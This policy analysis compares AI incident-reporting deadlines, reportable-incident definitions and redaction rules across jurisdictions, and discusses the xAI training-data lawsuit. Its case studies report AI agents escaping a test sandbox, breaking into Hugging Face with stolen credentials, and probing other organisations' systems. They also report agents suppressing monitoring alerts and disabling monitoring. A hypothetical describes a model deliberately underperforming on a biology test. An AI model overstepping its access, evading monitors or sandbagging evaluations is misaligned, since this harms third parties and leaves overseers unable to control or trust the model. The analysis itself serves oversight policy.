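The United States has a similar arrangement through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 that provided for access to major new models before and after release. CAISI has tested models jointly with UK AISI, and a short Royal Australian Air Force summary describes plans for it to evaluate major technology companies' models for cybersecurity and national security risks before release. CAISI is part of the home government of most of the companies that signed the Seoul commitments, so it has a better claim than UK AISI to the details they don't publish, but these agreements give it no more power to insist on them.

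In 2024 the British government planned to establish UK AISI in law, which the institute called a critical step towards the power and independence it needed. Two years later it is still a research organisation inside a government department. The government's AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

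A bill could require developers to give the institute access, and could set rules for what the institute publishes. But a bill that made the institute a separate body could also make it less open, because the Freedom of Information Act applies only to bodies that the law lists or designates. When Parliament created the Advanced Research and Invention Agency in 2022, it chose to leave the agency off the list.

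## How quickly must incidents be reported, and to whom?

The UK has no AI law that requires incident reports. California, New York, the EU and China require reports of some incidents, with deadlines from one hour to 15 days. But a short deadline achieves little if few events qualify. California's law probably did not require OpenAI to report the best-known AI accident of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

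The state rows below follow *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) and New York's amending bill, as posted on the State Senate's website. The EU rows follow the code's Safety and Security chapter and Article 73 of the AI Act. The Chinese row follows CAC's national rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025.

| Jurisdiction | Reportable event | Deadline | What starts the clock | Recipient | Follow-up |
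|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident | Cal OES | Amended report, optional |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | The developer determines that one has occurred, or learns enough to believe so reasonably | DIGIT, the DFS office | Amended report, optional |
| California and New York | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | The developer discovers the risk | A suitable authority, such as the police | None specified |
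| EU, general-purpose models | Serious incident | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | The company becomes aware of its model's involvement | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Updates at least every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution |
| EU, high-risk systems | Serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | The provider becomes aware of the incident | Market surveillance authority of the country where it happened | Investigation, and a complete report if the first was incomplete |
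| China | Cybersecurity incident rated "relatively major" or worse | 1, 2 or 4 hours, depending on the operator | The operator knows of the incident | For most companies, the provincial CAC office | Full analysis within 30 days of dealing with the incident |
| United Kingdom | None specific to frontier models | None | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Illinois also has a law similar to California's, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Its reporting deadline may differ from both California's and New York's, since New York copied most of California's law but chose a different deadline.

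### What starts the clock

Suppose an engineer reads a log on Monday 1 March 2027 that shows a model hid its actions from the company's monitoring software. A committee meets a week later and concludes that this was a critical safety incident. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident on 8 March, when the committee decided, and report as late as 23 March. In New York, the log alone might have given the company a reasonable belief on 1 March that an incident had occurred, in which case the report would be due on 4 March, four days before the committee met.

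New York's second trigger therefore matters almost as much as its shorter deadline, because it stops a company from gaining time by delaying a formal conclusion that an incident occurred. Under either law, though, a company with poor monitoring could go months without learning of an incident and still not miss a deadline. The states address this only indirectly, by requiring large developers to describe in their frameworks how they identify critical safety incidents, and to follow those frameworks.

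The EU code's clock starts when a company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a suspicion with "reasonable likelihood" is enough. How long the company then has depends on the harm:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights;
- ten days for a death;
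- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

A company gets twice as long to report a death as a cyberattack, probably because a cyberattack can still be spreading, so the authorities can do more with an early warning. It may also take longer to establish that a chatbot contributed to someone's death. The chapter specifies "business days" for some other deadlines but not for these, so they are presumably calendar days.

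These deadlines come from the code, so they bind only its signatories. The Act itself requires companies to report "without undue delay". A company such as Meta, which didn't sign, could argue that a report after eight days was prompt enough, though the AI Office would probably compare it with the code's five-day deadline.

### The 24-hour rule and what follows a first report

In California and New York, the 24-hour rule applies only once a critical safety incident has occurred. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require harm to have occurred, so the rule would mostly apply to continuing emergencies, such as an attack that has already injured people and could injure more. If a developer learned of a terrorist's plan to use its model to make a weapon, this rule would not require it to call the police, because no critical safety incident would have happened yet, though most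 companies presumably would call.

The report must go to an authority that suits the incident, but neither law names one. For an attack on a hospital network, this could be the police, a public health agency or a federal cybersecurity agency. That flexibility is sensible, but a company that hasn't decided in advance whom to notify could lose several of its 24 hours deciding.

A first report within three or five days will often be incomplete, so the EU code requires several reports. The first must cover the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the company's response, and what the company recommends that authorities do. Later reports add an analysis of the root cause. In California and New York, the company need only write a short statement and explain why the incident qualifies. If it learned a month later that the cause was a flaw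 in all its models, it could file an amended report but wouldn't have to, unless DIGIT used its rule-making power to demand follow-up information.

California and New York require every frontier developer, even one with too little revenue to count as large, to report critical safety incidents. In New York, the penalty for failing to report applies only to large developers and is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Both states can let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead, if a suitable one exists. New York's DIGIT would still receive a copy of each report at the same time as the federal authorities, but California's law doesn't give Cal OES that right.

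### How few events qualify

The two states define a critical safety incident in the same way. It can be any of these:

1. someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
3. a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
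4. a frontier model deceives its own developer in a dangerous way.

Under the first of these, a foreign government could steal the weights of the model that scored 57 on the biology test, without its filter, and the developer wouldn't have to tell either state unless someone got hurt. This is a serious gap, because a report of the theft is most useful before anyone uses the model. The EU code would require a report within five days.

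The second category is also narrow, because the laws set a high minimum for catastrophic risk, which for property is more than $1 billion in damage. New York's law adds that a fall in share value doesn't count as property damage. A cyberattack that cost hospitals $300 million and cut their owners' market value by $5 billion would still be below the threshold.

The law's fourth category of incident is the only one that can apply before anyone suffers harm. It applies when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" the developer has put in place. Deception doesn't count if it happens in a test meant to provoke it, and it must also show a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. CalMatters omits this category when it describes the law as covering only incidents that involve deaths, injuries or the materialisation of a catastrophic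 risk.

This clause covers only deception of the model's own developer, so a model that deceives a customer, another company or UK AISI doesn't qualify. A model that openly ignores an instruction may not qualify either, since disobedience isn't necessarily deception. The exclusion for evaluations lets companies test whether their models will deceive them without reporting every case they find. This is reasonable, because otherwise companies would have a reason to run fewer of these tests.

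The clause could be hard to apply to the biology test. Suppose the model scored 41 because it deliberately failed some questions to stay below the developer's threshold of 55. The exclusion for evaluations probably wouldn't apply, because the developer designed the test to measure knowledge of biology. The behaviour would also be deceptive and would undermine a control. But the developer would have to recognise that the model had failed on purpose, and then accept that this showed a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. Neither law defines that phrase, and the developer is the first to judge whether it applies.

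The EU's definition is broader and covers incidents that cause a single death or serious damage far below $1 billion. Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

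This list doesn't mention cyberattacks or stolen weights, although the code sets a five-day deadline for reporting both. The drafters evidently thought a serious cybersecurity breach would count as a serious incident. A company could argue that a voluntary code can't expand a definition in the Act, but the argument would be weaker coming from a company that had signed the code and so agreed to the deadline.

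The code also refers to near misses, a concept that doesn't appear in the Act. Hennis (2026) explains in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, a blog post for a training company, that signatories must consider near misses when they identify risks, reassess their frameworks and update their Model Reports. They don't have to report each one within days. The AI Office may therefore learn of a near miss only months later, from an updated Model Report, or not at all.

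Hennis also notes that, under one of the chapter's recitals, "reporting of a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing". This should make companies more willing to report doubtful cases, although the AI Office could still use the facts in a report to look for breaches of other duties.

### Models and high-risk systems in the EU

Article 73 of the Act sets a separate reporting rule for high-risk AI systems, which are products or services that use AI in sensitive areas such as employment, medical devices and emergency healthcare. A general-purpose model can be a component of such a system.

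Suppose a company builds software on a general-purpose model to decide which emergency patients to treat first. The software wrongly ranks a patient as a low priority, and the patient dies. The company has at most ten days to report to the market surveillance authority in the country where the patient died. If the model's developer has signed the code and has reason to suspect that its model contributed, it has ten days to tell the AI Office. One death could therefore lead to two reports, with ten-day periods that start on different days.

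The two rules share a definition but differ on cyberattacks. Article 73 has no five-day category, so an attack through a high-risk system is reportable only if it leads to one of the harms the Act lists. Article 73 does not cover most incidents in which a model escapes during its developer's own tests, because they involve no high-risk system. For those incidents, the question is whether the rules for general-purpose models apply to tests.

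### China's hours

China has the shortest deadlines in the table, but it didn't write them for AI. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report a relatively major cybersecurity incident, such as a leak of more than a million people's personal information. Central government bodies have two hours, and most other operators have four.

The duty falls on the operator whose own network or data suffers the harm. If a Chinese laboratory's AI agents broke into another company, that company would have to report within hours, perhaps without knowing that an AI model was responsible. The laboratory might not have to report unless its own systems were affected. The duty wouldn't cover a model that deceived its developer but harmed no network.

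The Interim Measures add a duty specific to generative AI. A provider that finds its service producing illegal content must stop it, correct the model by retraining or other means, and report to the authorities. The measures set no deadline in hours or days for this report. Like China's filing tests, the duty concerns forbidden content.

A British developer would have general duties too. Under data protection law, for example, an organisation normally has 72 hours to tell the regulator about a breach of personal data that puts people at risk. But it wouldn't have to report a model's escape if no personal data was involved.

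### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The models were supposed to stay inside an isolated environment, or sandbox. But according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, an agent found a previously unknown flaw in software that supplied code packages to the sandbox and used it to reach the internet. OpenAI's agents then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, apparently to look for the benchmark's solutions.

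Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The company disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, and said so publicly the next day.

If the event was reportable under each law and every deadline ran from 20 July, OpenAI would have had to report it no later than 25 July in the EU and 4 August in California. New York's deadline would have been 23 July, had its law been in force. That deadline could have been earlier if OpenAI's staff had already learned enough to suspect their own agents, for instance by comparing their logs with Hugging Face's announcement of 16 July.

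The event probably did not qualify in California. The categories for stolen weights and loss of control require an injury, and none is known to have occurred. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with cybersecurity benchmarks, and reported no effect on other customers' models or data. These effects fall far short of the $1 billion damage threshold.

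This leaves the deception clause. The agents got around one of OpenAI's controls by exploiting a software flaw, but that isn't obviously the same as deceiving the developer. They also used stolen credentials, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That looks more like deception, but its target was Hugging Face. The clause would fit better if the agents had hidden their escape from OpenAI's monitors.

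OpenAI could also rely on the exclusion for evaluations, since ExploitGym is meant to elicit hacking and getting out of a sandbox is a kind of hacking. But the exclusion probably doesn't apply, because nobody designed the test to see whether models would deceive or escape from OpenAI. This matters only if there was deception. On the known facts, California's law probably didn't require a report, and New York's wouldn't have either, because its definition is identical.

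The phrase "loss of control" is open to dispute. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to it in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. She argued that people were confusing autonomy with a faulty reward function, because OpenAI had given the models a task and the access they needed to perform it. In her view, the agents did the task badly or too literally. She could be right, and OpenAI could still have been unable to keep its agents out of another company's servers, which is presumably the kind of failure an incident law is meant to cover. But neither state's law defines "loss of control", so a company could use her argument to avoid reporting.

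In the EU, the case for a duty to report is stronger, since the code names cyberattacks and OpenAI has signed it. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the attack reportable under the Act, but warn that future incidents may not be. According to Hardwareluxx, other specialists think the Act's exemption for research and testing before release applies. However, that exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission claims authority over escapes that affect the EU's market.

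The models involved also matter. OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol and a second model, and described only the second as prerelease. If Sol was already on the EU market, OpenAI would find it harder to call the whole episode pre-market research. However, OpenAI later attributed the attack mainly to an internal research model.

### What OpenAI actually filed

OpenAI notified the EU by 23 July, at least two days before the code's deadline. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that day that the Commission had received the notification but gave no details, according to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. The notification doesn't show that OpenAI accepted a legal duty to report, because a company can report an incident as a precaution.

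Nobody outside California's government and OpenAI can be sure whether Cal OES received a report, because incident reports are exempt from records requests. The first yearly summary may include the attack, but without naming OpenAI.

The record for OpenAI's other incidents is less clear. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems left results and hints for other agents on DseWiki, a German site for software developers. Four researchers attributed 14,666 edits on 4,584 pages to 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). Some agents also tried to exploit security flaws in the site.

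Regnier said on 7 September that the Commission was aware of the wiki incident and had received "an incident report" from OpenAI, but he did not give the report's date. ABC Color and Hennis both took this as confirmation that OpenAI had filed a report about the wiki. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* reported 11 days after his statement that OpenAI had not filed one. Regnier may have meant the July report on Hugging Face, in which case Euractiv is right. Euractiv also dealt with each incident separately, so its account is probably more reliable.

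A report about the wiki may not have been required anyway. Hennis points out that nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and an inactive website full of agents' messages is hard to describe as serious harm to property. The attempts to exploit the site's flaws are a stronger reason to report, but a failed attempt looks more like a near miss.

The RubyGems incident, which OpenAI didn't formally report either, involved a public registry of software packages. Independent researchers said in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered vulnerability. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the attempted exploitation. Euractiv suggests OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly and reporting only its worst case. That explanation fits, but two unreported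 incidents of disputed seriousness are limited evidence for it.

### The Medicare portal and other delays

OpenAI identified its role in the Hugging Face attack within a week of the last recorded action, partly because the victim had noticed the intrusion and announced it. An incident involving a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, took longer to come to light. California's complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, which was before the Hugging Face attack, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). California says OpenAI and others identified similar intrusions, including some into government databases of sensitive health information, only after that attack.

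The deadlines in the table might not have shortened this delay, because they depend on what the developer knows. If OpenAI had first learned in September what its models had done in June, a report within 72 hours would have met the deadline but come about three months too late for the Australian officials who needed to secure the portal. California probably wouldn't have required a report, because reading confidential data causes no bodily injury.

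After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 test runs and found three incidents of its own, in which its models had entered the systems of three organisations, Hardwareluxx reports. Only this review could have triggered a reporting deadline. A law that required companies to report quickly but not to search their logs would therefore reward companies for not searching.

### The Attorney General's suit

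On 16 November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about safety, and that its unsafe development and testing are a public nuisance. Neither claim is brought under SB 53, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

That choice is consistent with OpenAI's known incidents falling outside SB 53's reporting duty, but it doesn't prove that they do. Bonta might have had other reasons, such as the wider range of orders a court can make under the older laws. The Unfair Competition Law allows $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The state could ask the court to count violations differently,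 and it also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct.

The suit's most important claim about reporting is that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents by the time of the suit, according to IBTimes UK. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) adds that the number OpenAI gave the state also exceeds what outside researchers had found. The incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks, and some may have been trivial.

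Bonta's office learned the total through a formal inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, in which it issued subpoenas. It says OpenAI still hasn't answered its detailed questions. The complaint, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), describes the company's answers as little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. The state also says OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety, according to KPBS.

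OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that it had published a detailed technical report and an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. He also said that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. The state needn't prove that OpenAI was worse than its rivals, but it is fair to ask how many incidents they have had. If OpenAI's total emerged only through a subpoena, other laboratories may have similar undisclosed totals.

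The complaint also mentions an episode that fits the deception clause better than the Hugging Face attack does. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This happened in ordinary use, so the exclusion for evaluations wouldn't apply. Suppressing an alert is arguably deceptive, because it leads the person watching to believe nothing has happened. OpenAI could still argue that the behaviour didn't materially increase catastrophic risk. If that argument failed, OpenAI had 15 days from discovery to tell Cal OES.

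### Proposals to change California's law

In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for "potential serious incidents", according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI defined these as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

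The Hugging Face attack would meet this definition, and so would the Medicare case if the allegations are true. The agents' use of the German wiki as a noticeboard probably wouldn't, because they mostly wrote on public pages. OpenAI's proposal would fill the gap left by laws that don't require companies to look for incidents. But the quoted wording concerns monitoring and sets no deadline for reporting what the company finds, so on its own it might not give the state any more information.

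In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". A panel of four experts published its recommendations on 18 November. CalMatters reports that they would shorten the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and expand what companies must report. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports that the deadline would be 24 hours for imminent catastrophic risks. The panel also recommended extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, and requiring independent testing.

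If the Hugging Face attack was reportable, a 48-hour limit in California would have made the report due on 22 July, a day before New York's date. But if California changed only the deadline, Cal OES would receive the same few reports sooner and might still not hear about an attack like this one. Widening the definition of a reportable incident would do more than shortening the 15-day deadline.

Defining incidents too widely would have drawbacks. If OpenAI had been required to report each of its 80 or more losses of control within 48 hours, the paperwork would have left its engineers less time to contain the agents, and officials might have missed the serious reports among the trivial ones. California could avoid this by asking for prompt reports when a model enters someone else's systems or disables its monitoring, and a monthly list of everything else. The list would also reveal patterns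 that no single report would show, such as repeated escapes through the same kind of flaw. The EU code already separates serious incidents from near misses, but it doesn't require a regular list.

The timing is uncertain. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reports that California's legislators return to Sacramento on 7 December and that Newsom wants them to pass his administration's draft bill within 30 days, before he leaves office. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has said he will move quickly to put "full incident reporting" into law, so the idea could survive if legislators miss that deadline. Congress could still block it by passing the FRONTIER Act in its current form.

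## What may be redacted, and who checks the redactions?

California and New York let developers decide what to redact from the documents they publish, and neither state requires anyone to approve the redactions beforehand or check them afterwards. California's Attorney General could use subpoenas and a court to find out what was missing from the redacted messages OpenAI sent him, but people who read a redacted system card have neither.

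### The rule in California and New York

The redaction rules in AGORA's copy of SB 53 and the New York State Senate's amending bill are almost word for word the same. A developer may redact a published document where this is necessary to:

1. protect the developer's trade secrets;
2. protect the developer's cybersecurity;
3. protect public safety;
4. protect the national security of the United States;
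5. comply with a federal or state law.

Embarrassment isn't a listed ground for redaction, so the developer in the biology example couldn't redact the score of 57 just to avoid bad headlines. A promise of confidentiality isn't a listed ground either, and the first ground covers only the developer's own secrets. If the university laboratory had lent the developer some private test questions, the developer would have to use the fifth ground and argue that trade secret law forbade it to publish them.

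Neither law defines "necessary", but the word should rule out redacting more than the problem requires. If one sample answer mentioned a hazardous technique, the developer could black out that answer but would struggle to justify also removing the grading method and the average score.

The developer must also describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as the reason for the redaction allows. The description might be "Removed for safety reasons" or "We removed two sentences about the stage at which the model helped most, because they would tell an attacker what to ask." Readers of the second note learn what kind of information is missing, how much, and why, without learning the information itself. The laws probably require something like the second note, but a company that published the first could claim that any more detail would be dangerous.

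The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years, but neither law specifies when that period starts. If it starts at publication, a company could delete the unredacted version of a March 2027 system card in March 2032. Neither law expressly lets Cal OES or DIGIT request that version in the meantime, so the rule mainly preserves evidence for a lawsuit.

Developers have to explain what they redact, but usually not what they leave out of a summary. Since the laws require only summaries of test results, developers will probably omit information far more often than they redact it. Redaction will probably matter more for frameworks in New York, which developers have to write in detail.

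### When a test result is a trade secret

California law treats information as a trade secret if its owner has taken steps to keep it secret and it is valuable because others don't know it, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). The federal definition is similar, requiring reasonable measures to keep the information secret and "independent economic value" from that secrecy.

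The 100 biology questions and their answer key would probably qualify if the developer had kept them on restricted servers. A rival that obtained them would save the cost of writing its own, and could train a model to do well on them. The instructions and tools that raised the model's score from 41 to 57 may be worth more, because a rival could use them to improve its products. Showing this material to UK AISI under a confidentiality agreement shouldn't end the protection, since such an agreement is a reasonable measure.

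The score is harder to defend as a trade secret. Rivals would like to know what the unfiltered model can do, so keeping the score secret has some value. But the developer's main loss from publishing it would probably come from customers and officials learning that the model had crossed a danger threshold, and a court might not accept that as the kind of value trade secret law protects. The developer's claim would be weaker still if it had published equivalent scores for its previous models.

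### When a test result is dangerous

Suppose the developer split its biology score by type of task and found that the model was excellent at one stage of laboratory work and poor at another. A specialist would want this breakdown to judge whether the model's weakness at that stage would stop an amateur. But someone planning an attack would learn from it which problems to bring to the model and which to solve some other way.

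Transcripts can be more dangerous to publish, because thousands of expert-graded answers would show which mistakes people make and which corrections work, even if each answer is available in a textbook. If the testers recorded the wording that got past the model's refusals, anyone with access to the released model could also try it.

The overall score, the number of questions, the experts' qualifications and the threshold help an attacker very little, but a specialist needs all of them to judge the test. A developer could therefore remove the dangerous material and still publish most of what McCaslin and colleagues recommend.

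Developers may also be tempted to redact ordinary science by calling it dangerous. Both state laws exclude from "catastrophic risk" any risk from information that is already public in a substantially similar form, unless the public source is an AI model of this kind. The redaction rules have no such exclusion, but it is hard to see why public safety would require a company to redact information that is already published.

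### Who could find an excessive redaction

The attorney general of either state could sue over an excessive redaction. New York penalizes large developers that fail to publish a "compliant document", and a document with unjustified redactions arguably isn't compliant. But the attorney general would first need a reason to suspect the redactions, and the New York law gives private citizens no right to sue. In California, an employee who works on these risks and knows what was redacted can report the breach with legal protection. DIGIT might be able to use its rule-making power to require developers to send it the unredacted originals.

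The AI Office is well placed to notice a bad redaction, because it should have the Model Report for the same model and could compare it with the system card. But it cannot enforce American law, and it must keep the report confidential.

Some companies have invited an outsider to read material withheld from the public. In October 2025, Anthropic published a partly redacted pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read a fuller version and published a review. Such a reviewer can tell the public whether the redacted passages support the report's conclusions. But the review was voluntary, and a company with more to hide could choose not to have one.

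Giving an AI regulator the power to overrule companies' secrecy claims may not be enough either, because the regulator might rarely use it. Oregon gave a state agency a similar power over drug price reports in 2018. Manufacturers must report costs and prices to the agency, which publishes most of the information. They can mark items as trade secrets, but the agency may publish those too if it decides that this is in the public interest. According to Justia's *Drugs & Biotech Opinion Summaries*, manufacturers have claimed thousands of trade secrets and the agency has published none of them. The claims may all have been good ones, or the agency may have lacked the staff to examine them, or it may have held back because the industry was suing over this power.

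### The EU's rules for officials and for the public

The EU code (Samwald and colleagues) lets companies that sign it withhold very little from the AI Office. A company may redact its Model Report only where a national security law that applies to the company requires it. An American developer that had used classified information in a nuclear weapons test could leave those passages out. It couldn't leave out the 100 biology questions because they were secret or dangerous, if they would otherwise belong in the report. The code relies on secure delivery and the AI Office's duty of confidentiality to protect such material. The code also requires companies to give the AI Office unredacted access to their frameworks, without exception.

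A company may redact an incident report only as far as other EU law requires, for example to remove a patient's name under data protection rules. American national security law doesn't justify redacting incident reports, although it can justify redacting Model Reports. If the US government ordered a company to keep the details of a cyberattack secret, the company could lawfully omit them from an updated Model Report but not from its incident report. It would presumably follow the US order and explain the omission to the AI Office.

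The rule for public summaries is much looser. Companies may remove "sensitive commercial information", which seems broader than "trade secrets" and might cover a score that a company feared would drive away customers. The code doesn't require the company to mark a cut, give a reason or show that the cut was necessary. A European reader may therefore not know that anything is missing, although the AI Office has the full report. In California, readers can see where text has been redacted, but there may be no official who has read the redacted text.

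| Document | What the developer may remove | Must it mark and explain the cut? | Who has the full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published frameworks and transparency reports, California and New York | Whatever it needs to remove on one of the five grounds | Yes, as far as the reason for the cut allows | The developer, for five years |
| Model Report, EU | What a national security law requires it to remove | The code doesn't specify | The AI Office, except for those passages |
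| Framework given to the AI Office, EU | Nothing | Not applicable | The AI Office |
| Incident report, EU | What other EU law requires it to remove | The code doesn't specify | The developer |
| Public summaries, EU | Sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards | No | The AI Office |
| Algorithm register, China | Not applicable, since the register has no field for test results | Not applicable | CAC offices |
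| Publications under the Seoul commitments, UK | Information that would increase risk, or commercial information if the harm outweighs the public benefit | No | Anyone the developer chooses to trust |

### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

A company can also argue that the government has no right to make it publish the information. Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, is making this argument in a case about AB 2013, a California law on training data. Since January 2026, the law has required developers to publish a high-level summary of the data behind their AI systems, including those released since 2022. The summary must cover 12 topics, such as where the data came from, how much there is and whether the developer paid for it (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

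xAI sued on 29 December 2025. Its complaint called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company argued that California was taking its property without compensation, forcing it to speak, and doing both through a law too vague to follow. The next day it published a short summary of its data which, it said, revealed no trade secrets.

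On 4 March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. On the property claim, he accepted that details of datasets could "hypothetically" be trade secrets (quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026), but found xAI's complaint too general and abstract. xAI had not alleged that its datasets were unique or that it cleaned its data in a distinctive way. A developer that called its biology test a trade secret would probably also have to explain what was special about it.

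The free-speech claim depends on how strictly a court examines the law, and there are three main possibilities. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show a compelling interest and a law closely fitted to it, and most laws fail. Under intermediate scrutiny, which courts use for much commercial speech, the state needs a substantial interest and a law that demands no more than necessary. The most lenient test, named after a case called *Zauderer*, covers purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures. (PPC Land describes *Zauderer* as stricter than intermediate scrutiny, but it is the other way round.)

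Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny because he thought the law probably concerned commercial speech, since the summaries help people choose between AI products. He reasoned that a law forcing a company to address the public directly would otherwise normally face strict scrutiny. He didn't believe xAI's claim that no consumer could use the summaries, but he thought there was too little evidence so far to tell whether the law required more disclosure than it needed. xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), but it needed to show that it was likely to win. He also found the vagueness claim premature, partly because xAI had used the disputed word "dataset" throughout its own complaint.

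xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. In its reply in July, California said that the summaries were factual information about a product, that they help people compare systems and see where biases might come from, and that xAI had still not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. xAI answered in September that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect.

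Other companies' responses to the law help the state defend it. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both published summaries without suing, and that OpenAI's is particularly general. If California accepts summaries like these, xAI will find it hard to argue that the law forces it to give up anything valuable, but the public won't learn much from them.

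The three appeal judges heard the case on 18 November. They seemed sceptical of xAI's position and cited recent Ninth Circuit rulings that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). Judge Danielle Forrest also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had published no decision by 28 November, and AB 2013 remains in force. The decision will settle only whether to suspend the law for now, so the case could continue for years whichever side wins.

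### How far the case reaches SB 53

The property argument is weaker against SB 53 than against AB 2013. Sokhansanj calls SB 53's redaction rule a "safety valve", because a company that may redact its trade secrets can hardly complain that the state has forced it to publish them. A company's claim also depends partly on whether it could reasonably have expected secrecy when it developed the information. AB 2013 covers systems released before it was passed, while SB 53 requires transparency reports only for new or substantially modified models.

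The drug-price ruling that the judges mentioned is about Oregon's law. A district court had held that publishing manufacturers' trade secrets in the public interest would be a taking that required compensation, according to Inverse Condemnation, a property law blog. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi*, Judges Koh and Bea (2025) disagreed about part of the appeal, but Koh's majority opinion reversed the lower court and upheld the law. The drug industry's trade association, PhRMA (2026), asked the Supreme Court to decide whether companies in "highly regulated" industries can have no reasonable expectation of keeping trade secrets. AI companies could argue that *Stolfi* doesn't apply to them because, unlike drug companies, they haven't been heavily regulated for decades.

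The free-speech argument could do more damage to SB 53, because permission to redact doesn't help a company that objects to publishing the report at all. The confidential filings look fairly safe from that argument. Part of the Appeal's *What you don't know can hurt you* explains that, after the Oregon case, a duty to report to the government faces strict scrutiny in the Ninth Circuit only if it requires a political or ideological statement. A summary of internal-use risks for Cal OES is unlikely to be one.

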